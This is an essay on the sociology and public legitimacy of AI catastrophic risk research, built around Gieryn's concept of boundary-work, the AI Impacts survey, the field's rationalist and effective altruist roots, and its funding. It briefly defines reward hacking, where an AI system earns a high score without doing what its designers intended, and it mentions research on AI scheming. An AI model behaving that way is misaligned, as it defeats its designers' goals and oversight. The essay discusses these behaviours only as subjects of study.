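# Boundary-work and the public legitimacy of AI catastrophic risk research

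## What is boundary-work, and when is a field legitimate?

AI catastrophic risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause disasters, up to human extinction, and how people might prevent them. It includes technical work on AI systems, forecasting and policy research. Much of it began outside universities, among people who met through blogs and charities, and scientists, journalists and officials still disagree about how seriously to take it. They disagree partly about the risk and partly about whether the researchers are doing science and who gets to decide that. Sociologists call this second kind of dispute boundary-work, a term for what people say and do to mark some claims, people or institutions as science and others as not.

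The reception of one survey illustrates what is at stake. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley, asked authors from six leading AI conferences and journals about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the answers of 2,778 of them. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Pillay (2024), writing in *Time*, treated the results as knowledge, saying that thanks to Katja Grace, the lead researcher, "we have some sense of how AI researchers are thinking about the future". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to answer them. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic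 Risks* that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.) Other critics in the same article objected that AI Impacts had taken grants from effective altruist (EA) funders. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," Grace replied, adding that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction.

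The same numbers could therefore be described as a finding about a profession or as the output of a subculture, and a reader who accepts the second description may dismiss them without examining the methods. Choosing the sample also meant drawing a boundary of this kind. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, which Mitchell also considered top AI venues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey in October 2025, which gave it a scholarly journal's approval but did not address the complaint about funding.

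### The communities behind the research

The rationalist community is the network that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members set out to reason better and began worrying about AI early. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has been a major funder of work on AI risk. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists think extinction would be terrible partly because future people would never get to live. The three overlap a good deal, but someone can be committed to any one of them without the others.

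"AI safety" is the usual name for the wider field, though people disagree about whether it covers all harms from AI or mainly the catastrophic ones. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Calling both men philosophers is itself a small piece of boundary-work, since Bostrom taught at Oxford and Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer. On this account, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their philosophical worry into a technical agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with present harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

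Outsiders have noticed how tightly knit the AI safety community is. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues carried out an ethnography of its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and risks thinking too much alike. It is possible to take long-term risks seriously without aligning with this community. In a position paper, the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch says it takes these risks seriously, but it faults longtermism and effective altruism for gaps in their thinking and for the resources they attract.

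### From a criterion of science to a practice

Philosophers once hoped to settle such disputes by defining science. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Comte held that only science used reasoning and observation to establish laws of nature. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the criterion that a theory is scientific only if some possible evidence could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton focused instead on the norms scientists are supposed to follow, which are to share their results, judge claims regardless of who makes them, put private interest aside and be systematically sceptical.

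By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search for a criterion separating science from non-science had failed. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, explained that the proposed marks of science turn up in activities that nobody calls science, and that working scientists often lack them. The philosopher Larry Laudan dismissed demarcation as a "pseudo-problem". The AI Impacts survey shows the difficulty. It easily passes Popper's test as a report of what researchers believe, because anyone can check it by running another poll, but it does much worse as a guide to whether AI will kill everyone. The test doesn't help in deciding which of the two the survey is.

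Gieryn was struck that people draw the line between science and other activities every day anyway. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. Jobs, grants and public trust depend on such decisions, so Gieryn proposed to study how people make them. His 1983 paper defines boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science (its methods, practitioners or values) in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. The paper's main case shows why the word "selected" is important.

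### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

John Tyndall was a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the decades after Darwin published *The Origin of Species*. Science then offered few careers in Britain, and Tyndall wanted it to have public money and a place in education. The Church stood in the way because it had power over schools and universities and claimed authority over natural events. When cattle plague came in 1865 and cholera in 1866, clergymen led days of national prayer against them. Tyndall encouraged a proposal to test whether such prayers worked by having the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious debate. Engineers and craftsmen were also an obstacle, because self-educated men had built the steam engines and many Britons concluded that industry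 did not need scientific research.

When Tyndall argued against the clergy, he described science as useful and empirical. He said that it improved the nation's material condition, and that scientists checked their theories against observed facts and accepted no authority but nature. Religion, in his account, offered comfort and poetry.

Tyndall described science as theoretical and pure when he distinguished it from engineering. He said brewers had learned by long experience "the conditions, not the reasons, of success", so their beer often went sour and they could not explain why. He also contrasted scientists' desire for knowledge with mechanics' desire for money. On the question of usefulness, he now asked what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had. Although he had praised observable facts to the clergy, he also said that science turns the visible world into "the symbol of an invisible one".

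Gieryn argues that each description suited its purpose. If science was worth having only for its industrial profits, Gladstone's government could tell industrialists to pay for it, as Gladstone often did. Oxford and Cambridge were more likely to make room for a discipline of the mind than for a way of making money. Gieryn calls this kind of boundary-work expansion, because it aims to claim authority in territory that another profession holds.

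The effect of Tyndall's boundary-work is harder to judge. By 1914 public money for civil research had reached £2 million, 3.6% of civil expenditure, but many other events in those years could also explain the increase. Gieryn says only that Tyndall's ideology "seems to have improved the fortunes of science". Tyndall faced the engineers directly on only one matter, the lighting of Britain's lighthouses. The Board of Trade took the engineers' advice, and Tyndall resigned in protest.

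### The phrenologists and the National Academy

Expulsion, which Gieryn called "monopolization" in 1983, is boundary-work against a rival who also claims to be a scientist. An example is phrenology, the doctrine that the brain consists of separate organs for separate faculties, so that a trained person can read character by feeling the bumps on a skull. George Combe, its leading champion in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820, but the city's anatomists wanted to exclude phrenology from science.

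They and their allies said that Combe's religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement and that his theory was too vague to test. They had evidence for the second charge. Phrenologists located sexual activity in the cerebellum and held that men had the larger one, but the philosopher William Hamilton measured cerebellums and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and that Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. The two also disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Combe told audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whom the experts of their day had also rejected. Hamilton asked him to produce one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology.

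Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later took up some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, but the scientific community never admitted Combe. A discipline can therefore accept part of an outsider's programme while still excluding the outsider, which is relevant to any field with awkward origins.

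Gieryn's last case concerns scientists' efforts to protect their autonomy from outside control. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was learning from American research, and the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences defended open publication in a report. The panel argued that universities do basic research, which yields knowledge of nature rather than instructions for building hardware, so the leaks must come from equipment sales and espionage, and the government should leave university science alone. But the panel also reminded legislators that American technology rests on this basic research, and hinted that it deserved more money. It thus separated basic research from technology when arguing against secrecy, but stressed the connection between them when discussing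 funding. The panel had not clearly won, since the administration was already planning a further review of publication controls when Gieryn was writing.

Gieryn says that no one can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad faith". Science is both pure and applied, and both theoretical and empirical. Those tensions give its spokesmen several true descriptions to choose from, and their interests guide the choice.

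### Who draws the line, and who works across it

In a later chapter, *Cultural Boundaries*, Gieryn includes journalists, judges and ordinary people, as well as scientists, among those who do boundary-work. Gieryn also distinguishes boundaries that people are fighting over from boundaries so settled that nobody thinks about them. The example of a contested boundary comes from the 2005 trial in Pennsylvania over whether a school board could bring intelligent design into science classes. The example of a settled one is a laboratory building at Stanford, where researchers do their experiments and nobody asks whether the work is science.

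AI risk is unsettled. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) promises readers "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The essay opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker refused, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. Before anyone can test a claim in public, the parties have to agree on where to test it and who should judge, a problem Combe and Hamilton would have recognised.

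People can also cooperate across a boundary without agreeing on much. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of a natural history museum at Berkeley, which depended on its director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers. An animal specimen could be evidence to the director and a payment to the trapper. Star and Griesemer called such a thing a boundary object, meaning something that groups with different aims can all use because each interprets it in its own way. After the idea became popular, Star protested in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept* that most people who used it had kept the flexible meaning and dropped the rest, including the working arrangements that let people move between a loose common version and their own precise one.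 "AI safety" has the flexible meaning, but by Star's standard that alone does not make it a boundary object.

Some institutions do this work full time. In the Belfer Center's *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, the political scientist David Guston and six colleagues described boundary organisations as bodies that answer to principals in both politics and science and produce something for each. They hypothesised that these organisations help useful knowledge spread. Agricultural extension services, which bring research to farmers, are one example. Cash (2001) found that boundary organisations connected with them mediate between science and policy at local, state and national levels.

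### Kinds of legitimacy

Winning a boundary dispute brings legitimacy, a general perception that an activity is desirable or proper. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms. An activity has pragmatic legitimacy when it serves its audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy when the audience judges it to be right, and cognitive legitimacy when it is easy to understand or, in the strongest case, taken for granted.

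A field can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. A company might pay for safety research because it makes products more reliable, yet think talk of extinction is absurd. Dietterich supported the goal and wanted more research, with funding "to carefully assess each risk and benefit", but he objected to the survey's assumptions and questioned the value of asking people to guess. Grace and colleagues likewise found broad agreement among AI researchers that work on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority. This is some evidence that the aim has moral legitimacy, but little evidence about the standing of the people who first took it up.

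Legitimacy also depends on the audience. Reinecke and Bommel list civil society groups, government, the media and industry associations among those who confer it, and these groups may disagree. Combe successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons on phrenological grounds, although Edinburgh's learned institutions would not accept him. Similarly, an AI risk researcher might be taken seriously by a minister but not by a computer science department, or the reverse. The contest for acceptance by established scholars has its own rules, and the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of it in 2005.

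### What the approach cannot decide

In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) examined further disputes, including cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else. Hamilton's measurements were still either correct or incorrect, and a history of who was refused a lecture hall cannot settle which, so it cannot show that phrenology merely lost a political fight. In the Pennsylvania trial, one lawyer defined science by data and testing, and the other by openness to unconventional ideas. Gieryn is firm that sociologists should study how each definition serves its side and leave it to others to judge between them.

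The approach can therefore explain how people gain and lose credibility, but not who deserves it. Anyone whom experts have rejected can appeal to Galileo as Combe did, including people the experts were right to reject. Similarly, tracing a claim to a subculture does not refute it.

Most of the evidence for judging the AI Impacts survey is in its answers. The team asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the chance by a given year. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away under one wording and 34 under the other, which is a good reason to distrust the dates. The extinction estimates were more consistent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of the four versions of that question gave a median of 5% and the other gave 10%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and Grace and colleagues concede that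 their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Readers can weigh this evidence without knowing who paid for the survey, though the funding is a fair reason to examine the wording more closely.

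## How closely is AI catastrophic risk research tied to the rationalist community?

The critics who objected to AI Impacts' grants were pointing to one of several ties between researchers and the rationalist and effective altruist movements. A researcher may work on ideas that began among rationalists, take effective altruist money, live with members of either movement, or share the movements' beliefs. People tend to conflate these ties in public argument, treating a grant as evidence of belief, but each needs to be assessed separately. The field's central question comes largely from the rationalists and a few allied philosophers, although much of its technical content does not. Its charitable funding comes overwhelmingly from donors linked to effective altruism, and rationalists handle only a little of it. Social ties are dense at the centre of the field. There is little good evidence on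 what most of its researchers think of either movement.

### Warnings before the community

Concern about AI catastrophe predates the people now associated with it, though Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who raised it in the 1960s, did not found a field. In a 1960 essay, Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and might come to dominate them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* concludes from the essay that existential risk is inherent in the way people conceive of AI. Five years later Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided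 it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

### From the blogs to the AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky found much of his audience through blogging. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006 with Yudkowsky as a main contributor, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in. Transformer criticizes the field but is part of the same funding network.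 Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, which has close links to effective altruism.

Academia was involved from early on. In a 2003 philosophy paper, Nick Bostrom published the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI with the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips turns everything else into them. Two years later Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which sponsored Overcoming Bias in its first years. An insider's essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, describes the people who started both movements as largely academics and individual technologists who passed on a culture that admires "wizard power", such as original research, more than "king power", such as raising an army of researchers.

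Effective altruism joined this line in the 2010s. It began as a small community interested in malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and some of its founders worked in Oxford alongside Bostrom's institute. Effective altruists choose causes by asking how large a problem is, how few people are working on it and how far money would help. A possible extinction that almost nobody was studying did well on the first two questions, though people could disagree about the third. The movement also had donors. Rao, a blogger who has watched the rationalists for nearly twenty years, describes in *EA Safety* (2026) their growth from a blog to a "powerhouse institutional landscape", which he now calls "the EA formation".

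Members of the rationalist community also went to work at AI companies, and some helped start them. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and is now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history in the community. Torres also credits Yudkowsky with a large part in getting DeepMind founded and funded. Others later moved between companies, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

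Other parts of the field originated outside the rationalist community. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five problems, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* lists as negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift (conditions unlike those a system was trained in). Machine learning researchers were already studying safe exploration and distributional shift for practical reasons, such as stopping robots from breaking themselves. Stuart Russell was an established computer scientist when he founded a centre for this research at Berkeley in 2016. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes standards of evidence for the field modelled on those in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. The rationalists' main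 contribution was the claim that these problems could end in catastrophe, while much of the method for working on them came from elsewhere.

### One epistemic community?

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is the fullest scholarly description of the network. It was published in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had kept meeting the same close-knit group at AI events. In 2022, large sums from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune began going to the group's causes, and Ahmed wanted to see how the money would affect them. The team also asked themselves why the work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023.

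They claim that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They name effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as its foundations. Rationalism is not on that list, which is consistent with effective altruism having become the main source of careers and funding.

The study is qualitative and borrows from the sociology of science the idea of an epistemic culture, the set of practices through which a group comes to think it knows things. It examines those practices at four sites: web forums and career advice, where newcomers pick up the vocabulary and learn which jobs are worth having; forecasting, which puts numbers and dates on the danger; research papers; and prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community has chosen. Ahmed and colleagues argue that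 building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined student whose employer, friends and sources of evidence all come to belong to the same social world. The student joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those same forums.

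This is a persuasive description of how the centre of the field holds together, but a weaker claim about the field's extent. All four sites are places where the community gathers, so a researcher who never visits them would not show up in the study, which explicitly leaves parallel communities aside. The study also appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers, as Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf explained that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the community or too quick to generalise. There may have been good reasons for this arrangement, but it is odd for work that criticises a group for not looking outside itself.

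Some of Ahmed's most useful observations are about people at the edges of the effective altruist community. Computer science professors who did not share the community's beliefs took grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation to buy themselves out of teaching, and thought of the money as just another grant. Other people had friends in the community and wore effective altruist merchandise, but said they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas.

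The later literature has not always kept this variety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the phrase "epistemic community" to alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance researchers generally, and says that shared commitments, methods and funding networks bind them. Evidence from four sites cannot support so broad a claim. A doctoral student who studies the inner workings of neural networks in a university department may share the methods but not the commitments or funding networks.

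### Why the field built its own institutions

Universities did not want alignment research. Until quite recently, most academics regarded it as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". American federal agencies also had little interest in funding the work, so researchers turned to donors who already shared their worry about AI.

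Universities also lacked the equipment. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies that owned such models kept them closed. Academic publishing was also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in this field. The delay is a bigger problem for someone who expects human-level AI within two years.

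The companies had the chips, but they also had reasons to control what their staff said. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked drafts for unflattering implications, and said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Non-profits such as Apollo and Redwood Research gave researchers more freedom than they would have at a company and let them work faster than they could at a university.

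Publishing changed too. Machine learning researchers generally post papers online before review, and Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter already. Alignment researchers differ in that some publish first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough to join the Alignment Forum; a writer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, partly by posting good work on LessWrong. In 2023 Krueger asked non-academic researchers why they did not submit to the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and did not want to submit. There seems to be no good count of how much of the field's work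 appears only on the forums.

AI catastrophic risk research has drawn scrutiny from outsiders. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, "reinvent" methods already in the literature. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the tastes of the AI company Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on AI "scheming" to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that a small set of overlapping authors, all worried about the same thing, may over-interpret in the same way. Its writers take the risk seriously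 and want better evidence for it.

Navaie made a first measurement of the problem in a pilot, coding ten alignment papers against a list of good practices. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though with so small a sample, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations openly, which closed sects don't usually do. Navaie was the only coder, and the pilot had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, so we cannot tell whether the habit of not citing outside checks comes from the field's origins or from machine learning in general.

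Conventional peer review would not have fixed all of this. It is unpaid and slow, and enough reviewers now hand the job to chatbots that ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, has condemned the practice. But Transformer is probably right that the field gave up both quality control and the trust, deserved or not, that the public gives to people with credentials and reviewed papers.

### Where the money comes from

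Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete figures for charitable funding. It lists Manifund itself among the funders, many of its numbers are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give through one another. The approximate figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
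| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| All others listed | 52 | 273 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025. Most of its funding comes from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of the remaining listed money also came from funders rooted in or close to effective altruism. The clearest exception is Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, which supplied under 2%.

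Coefficient's share should fall to about 54% in 2026, because the other funders together expect to grow faster. A little over a third of their added money is due to come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. As of 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the safety-related grants it was finalising in June, so its share of that increase is still a forecast. There are also fewer independent donors than funders. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $34 million and Moskovitz gave $29 million. Both also gave to Lightcone Commons.

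Lightcone Commons is the clearest example of specifically rationalist funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced it in July 2026, and Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander are among the people who evaluate applications. Its expected $45 million is between 2% and 3% of the year's total. Most of the AI safety funding that people attribute to rationalists comes from effective altruists.

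These shares cover only philanthropy, not what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. Mixed funding is becoming more common. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers, but also Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and a fund supported by an association of AI companies. The Georgetown centre itself began with Open Philanthropy money, which shows how hard it is to find a donor with no connection. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million with backers that include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Other organisations still rely heavily on one donor. The research group Epoch AI lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone on its *Support Us* page.

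Coefficient has argued against its own dominance. Its post *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that additional donors would create a more effective coalition and could back organisations that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation is not well placed to support. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The figures for AI safety show that there are few donors, but not what the recipients believe. Coefficient's recent grants include $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up.

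Williams (2026) makes a different complaint, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Donating shares doesn't address friendships with people at the companies or the prospect of a job there.

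### Friends, colleagues and newcomers

The evidence on friendships is anecdotal but hard to dismiss. Transformer reports that almost any safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, began as a project of Christiano's research centre and has hired people from the AI companies, Coefficient, Longview and the effective altruist careers service 80,000 Hours. The funder, the evaluator, the government office and the companies are thus linked by a few personal connections. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled this in good faith. Academics also marry each other, but most do not test products made by their friends' employers.

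Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that a stranger needs vetting, but "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". A field that recruits through personal acquaintance will continue to resemble its founders for some time, even if nobody intends it.

The field may not be able to keep relying on the rationalist community for recruits. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. By a rough count, the number of people working full time at AI safety organisations grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, and such counts miss university researchers who do safety work without calling it that. Many of the MATS applicants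 must have come from outside the rationalist community, which has surely not grown twentyfold. They still train in programmes that effective altruist donors pay for, and some will make friends in the community and adopt its outlook, while others will take only the training, as the professors with teaching buyouts did.

### What the researchers believe

Critics often infer belief from one of the other ties. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", on the grounds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first effective altruists and that its IPO will send billions of dollars to the movement. These points concern one founder's past and where some shareholders' money may go, and they don't show what the company's employees think. Torres had been more careful with Hendrix two years earlier,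 saying that many employees of the leading AI companies either reject the ideologies in question or don't know how close they are to them, and mentioning contacts at DeepMind who were critical of the whole outlook.

Taking the risk seriously also doesn't make someone part of the rationalist community. Many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey saw a real chance of extinction, and most of them probably don't read LessWrong. A person can hold that view without caring about the far future or the best way to give to charity.

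A direct count of rationalists and effective altruists among safety researchers would help, but it is difficult to do well. Surveys of alignment researchers have recruited by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which misses people who don't read those sites. The answer also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. If the list consists of organisations that effective altruist donors support, the share with effective altruist ties will be high by construction, and it will fall if the list adds university groups that work on robustness or security. Even a well-drawn sample might undercount, because some people have a reason not to disclose their ties. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention that a project was related to effective altruism.

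## How did academic AI researchers come to take the subject up?

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2021) recounts in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the panel was sceptical of the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

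In surveys of AI researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction both in 2016, when some of the discipline's best-known figures were ridiculing the idea, and in 2023. The surveys therefore don't quite show that researchers changed their minds. The bigger change was in how many prominent scientists would voice the worry in public, and in whether a researcher could work on it without leaving the discipline.

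### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the dismissal its most famous form. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) quoted him telling a San Francisco conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He had explained the comparison in a 2015 interview, which Ciencia en Canoa (2015) reposted. He said that some technology nobody has heard of might let a computer turn evil in hundreds of years, but that people have never set foot on Mars, "so how can we productively worry about this problem now?" In the same answer he said he didn't know what would happen in five years, which fits poorly with his confidence about the next hundred. By 2017, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business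 (2017), he was also saying that hype about evil AI covered up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

Ng's better point was that nobody could yet do useful work on the danger. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replies that making AI safe may take longer than building it, so people should start early even if the danger is far off. His conclusion follows only if early work helps, which was hard to show in 2015.

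Researchers also had reasons for silence that had little to do with the merits of the concern. A machine learning researcher writing in New Scientist (*Facing AI extinction*, 2023) had once assumed that colleagues had good reasons for not worrying, but after ten years in the field thought the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence and had turned to narrower tasks such as driving. According to Yampolskiy, some people also wanted to keep quiet in case talk of danger cost AI its funding or brought in regulators. In Gieryn's terms, they were protecting the discipline's autonomy.

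### Two readings of one survey

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing against *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. According to its subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believe AI threatens humanity. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that AAAI had sent one question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for their long records in the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

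According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported that 92% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also quoted some of the fellows' comments, including one that called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same answers would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They said that Bostrom's survey had asked about harm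 and had gone to the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

Dafoe and Russell were right that someone can expect a danger in forty years and still think people should prepare for it now, as many do with climate change. But their figure was weaker than they made it sound, because it combined mildly bad outcomes with catastrophe and only 29 of the hundred researchers had answered Bostrom's survey.

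Etzioni apologised for repeating the Trump comparison and said that both sides wanted to judge the risk from data. Their views were closer than the quarrel suggested. In 2016 he also told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. He later wrote an article on how to tell if AI is about to destroy civilization. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists his warning signs, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. One such test, the Winograd puzzles, requires a machine to work out what a pronoun refers to, and language models mastered it years ago.

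### Who counts as an expert?

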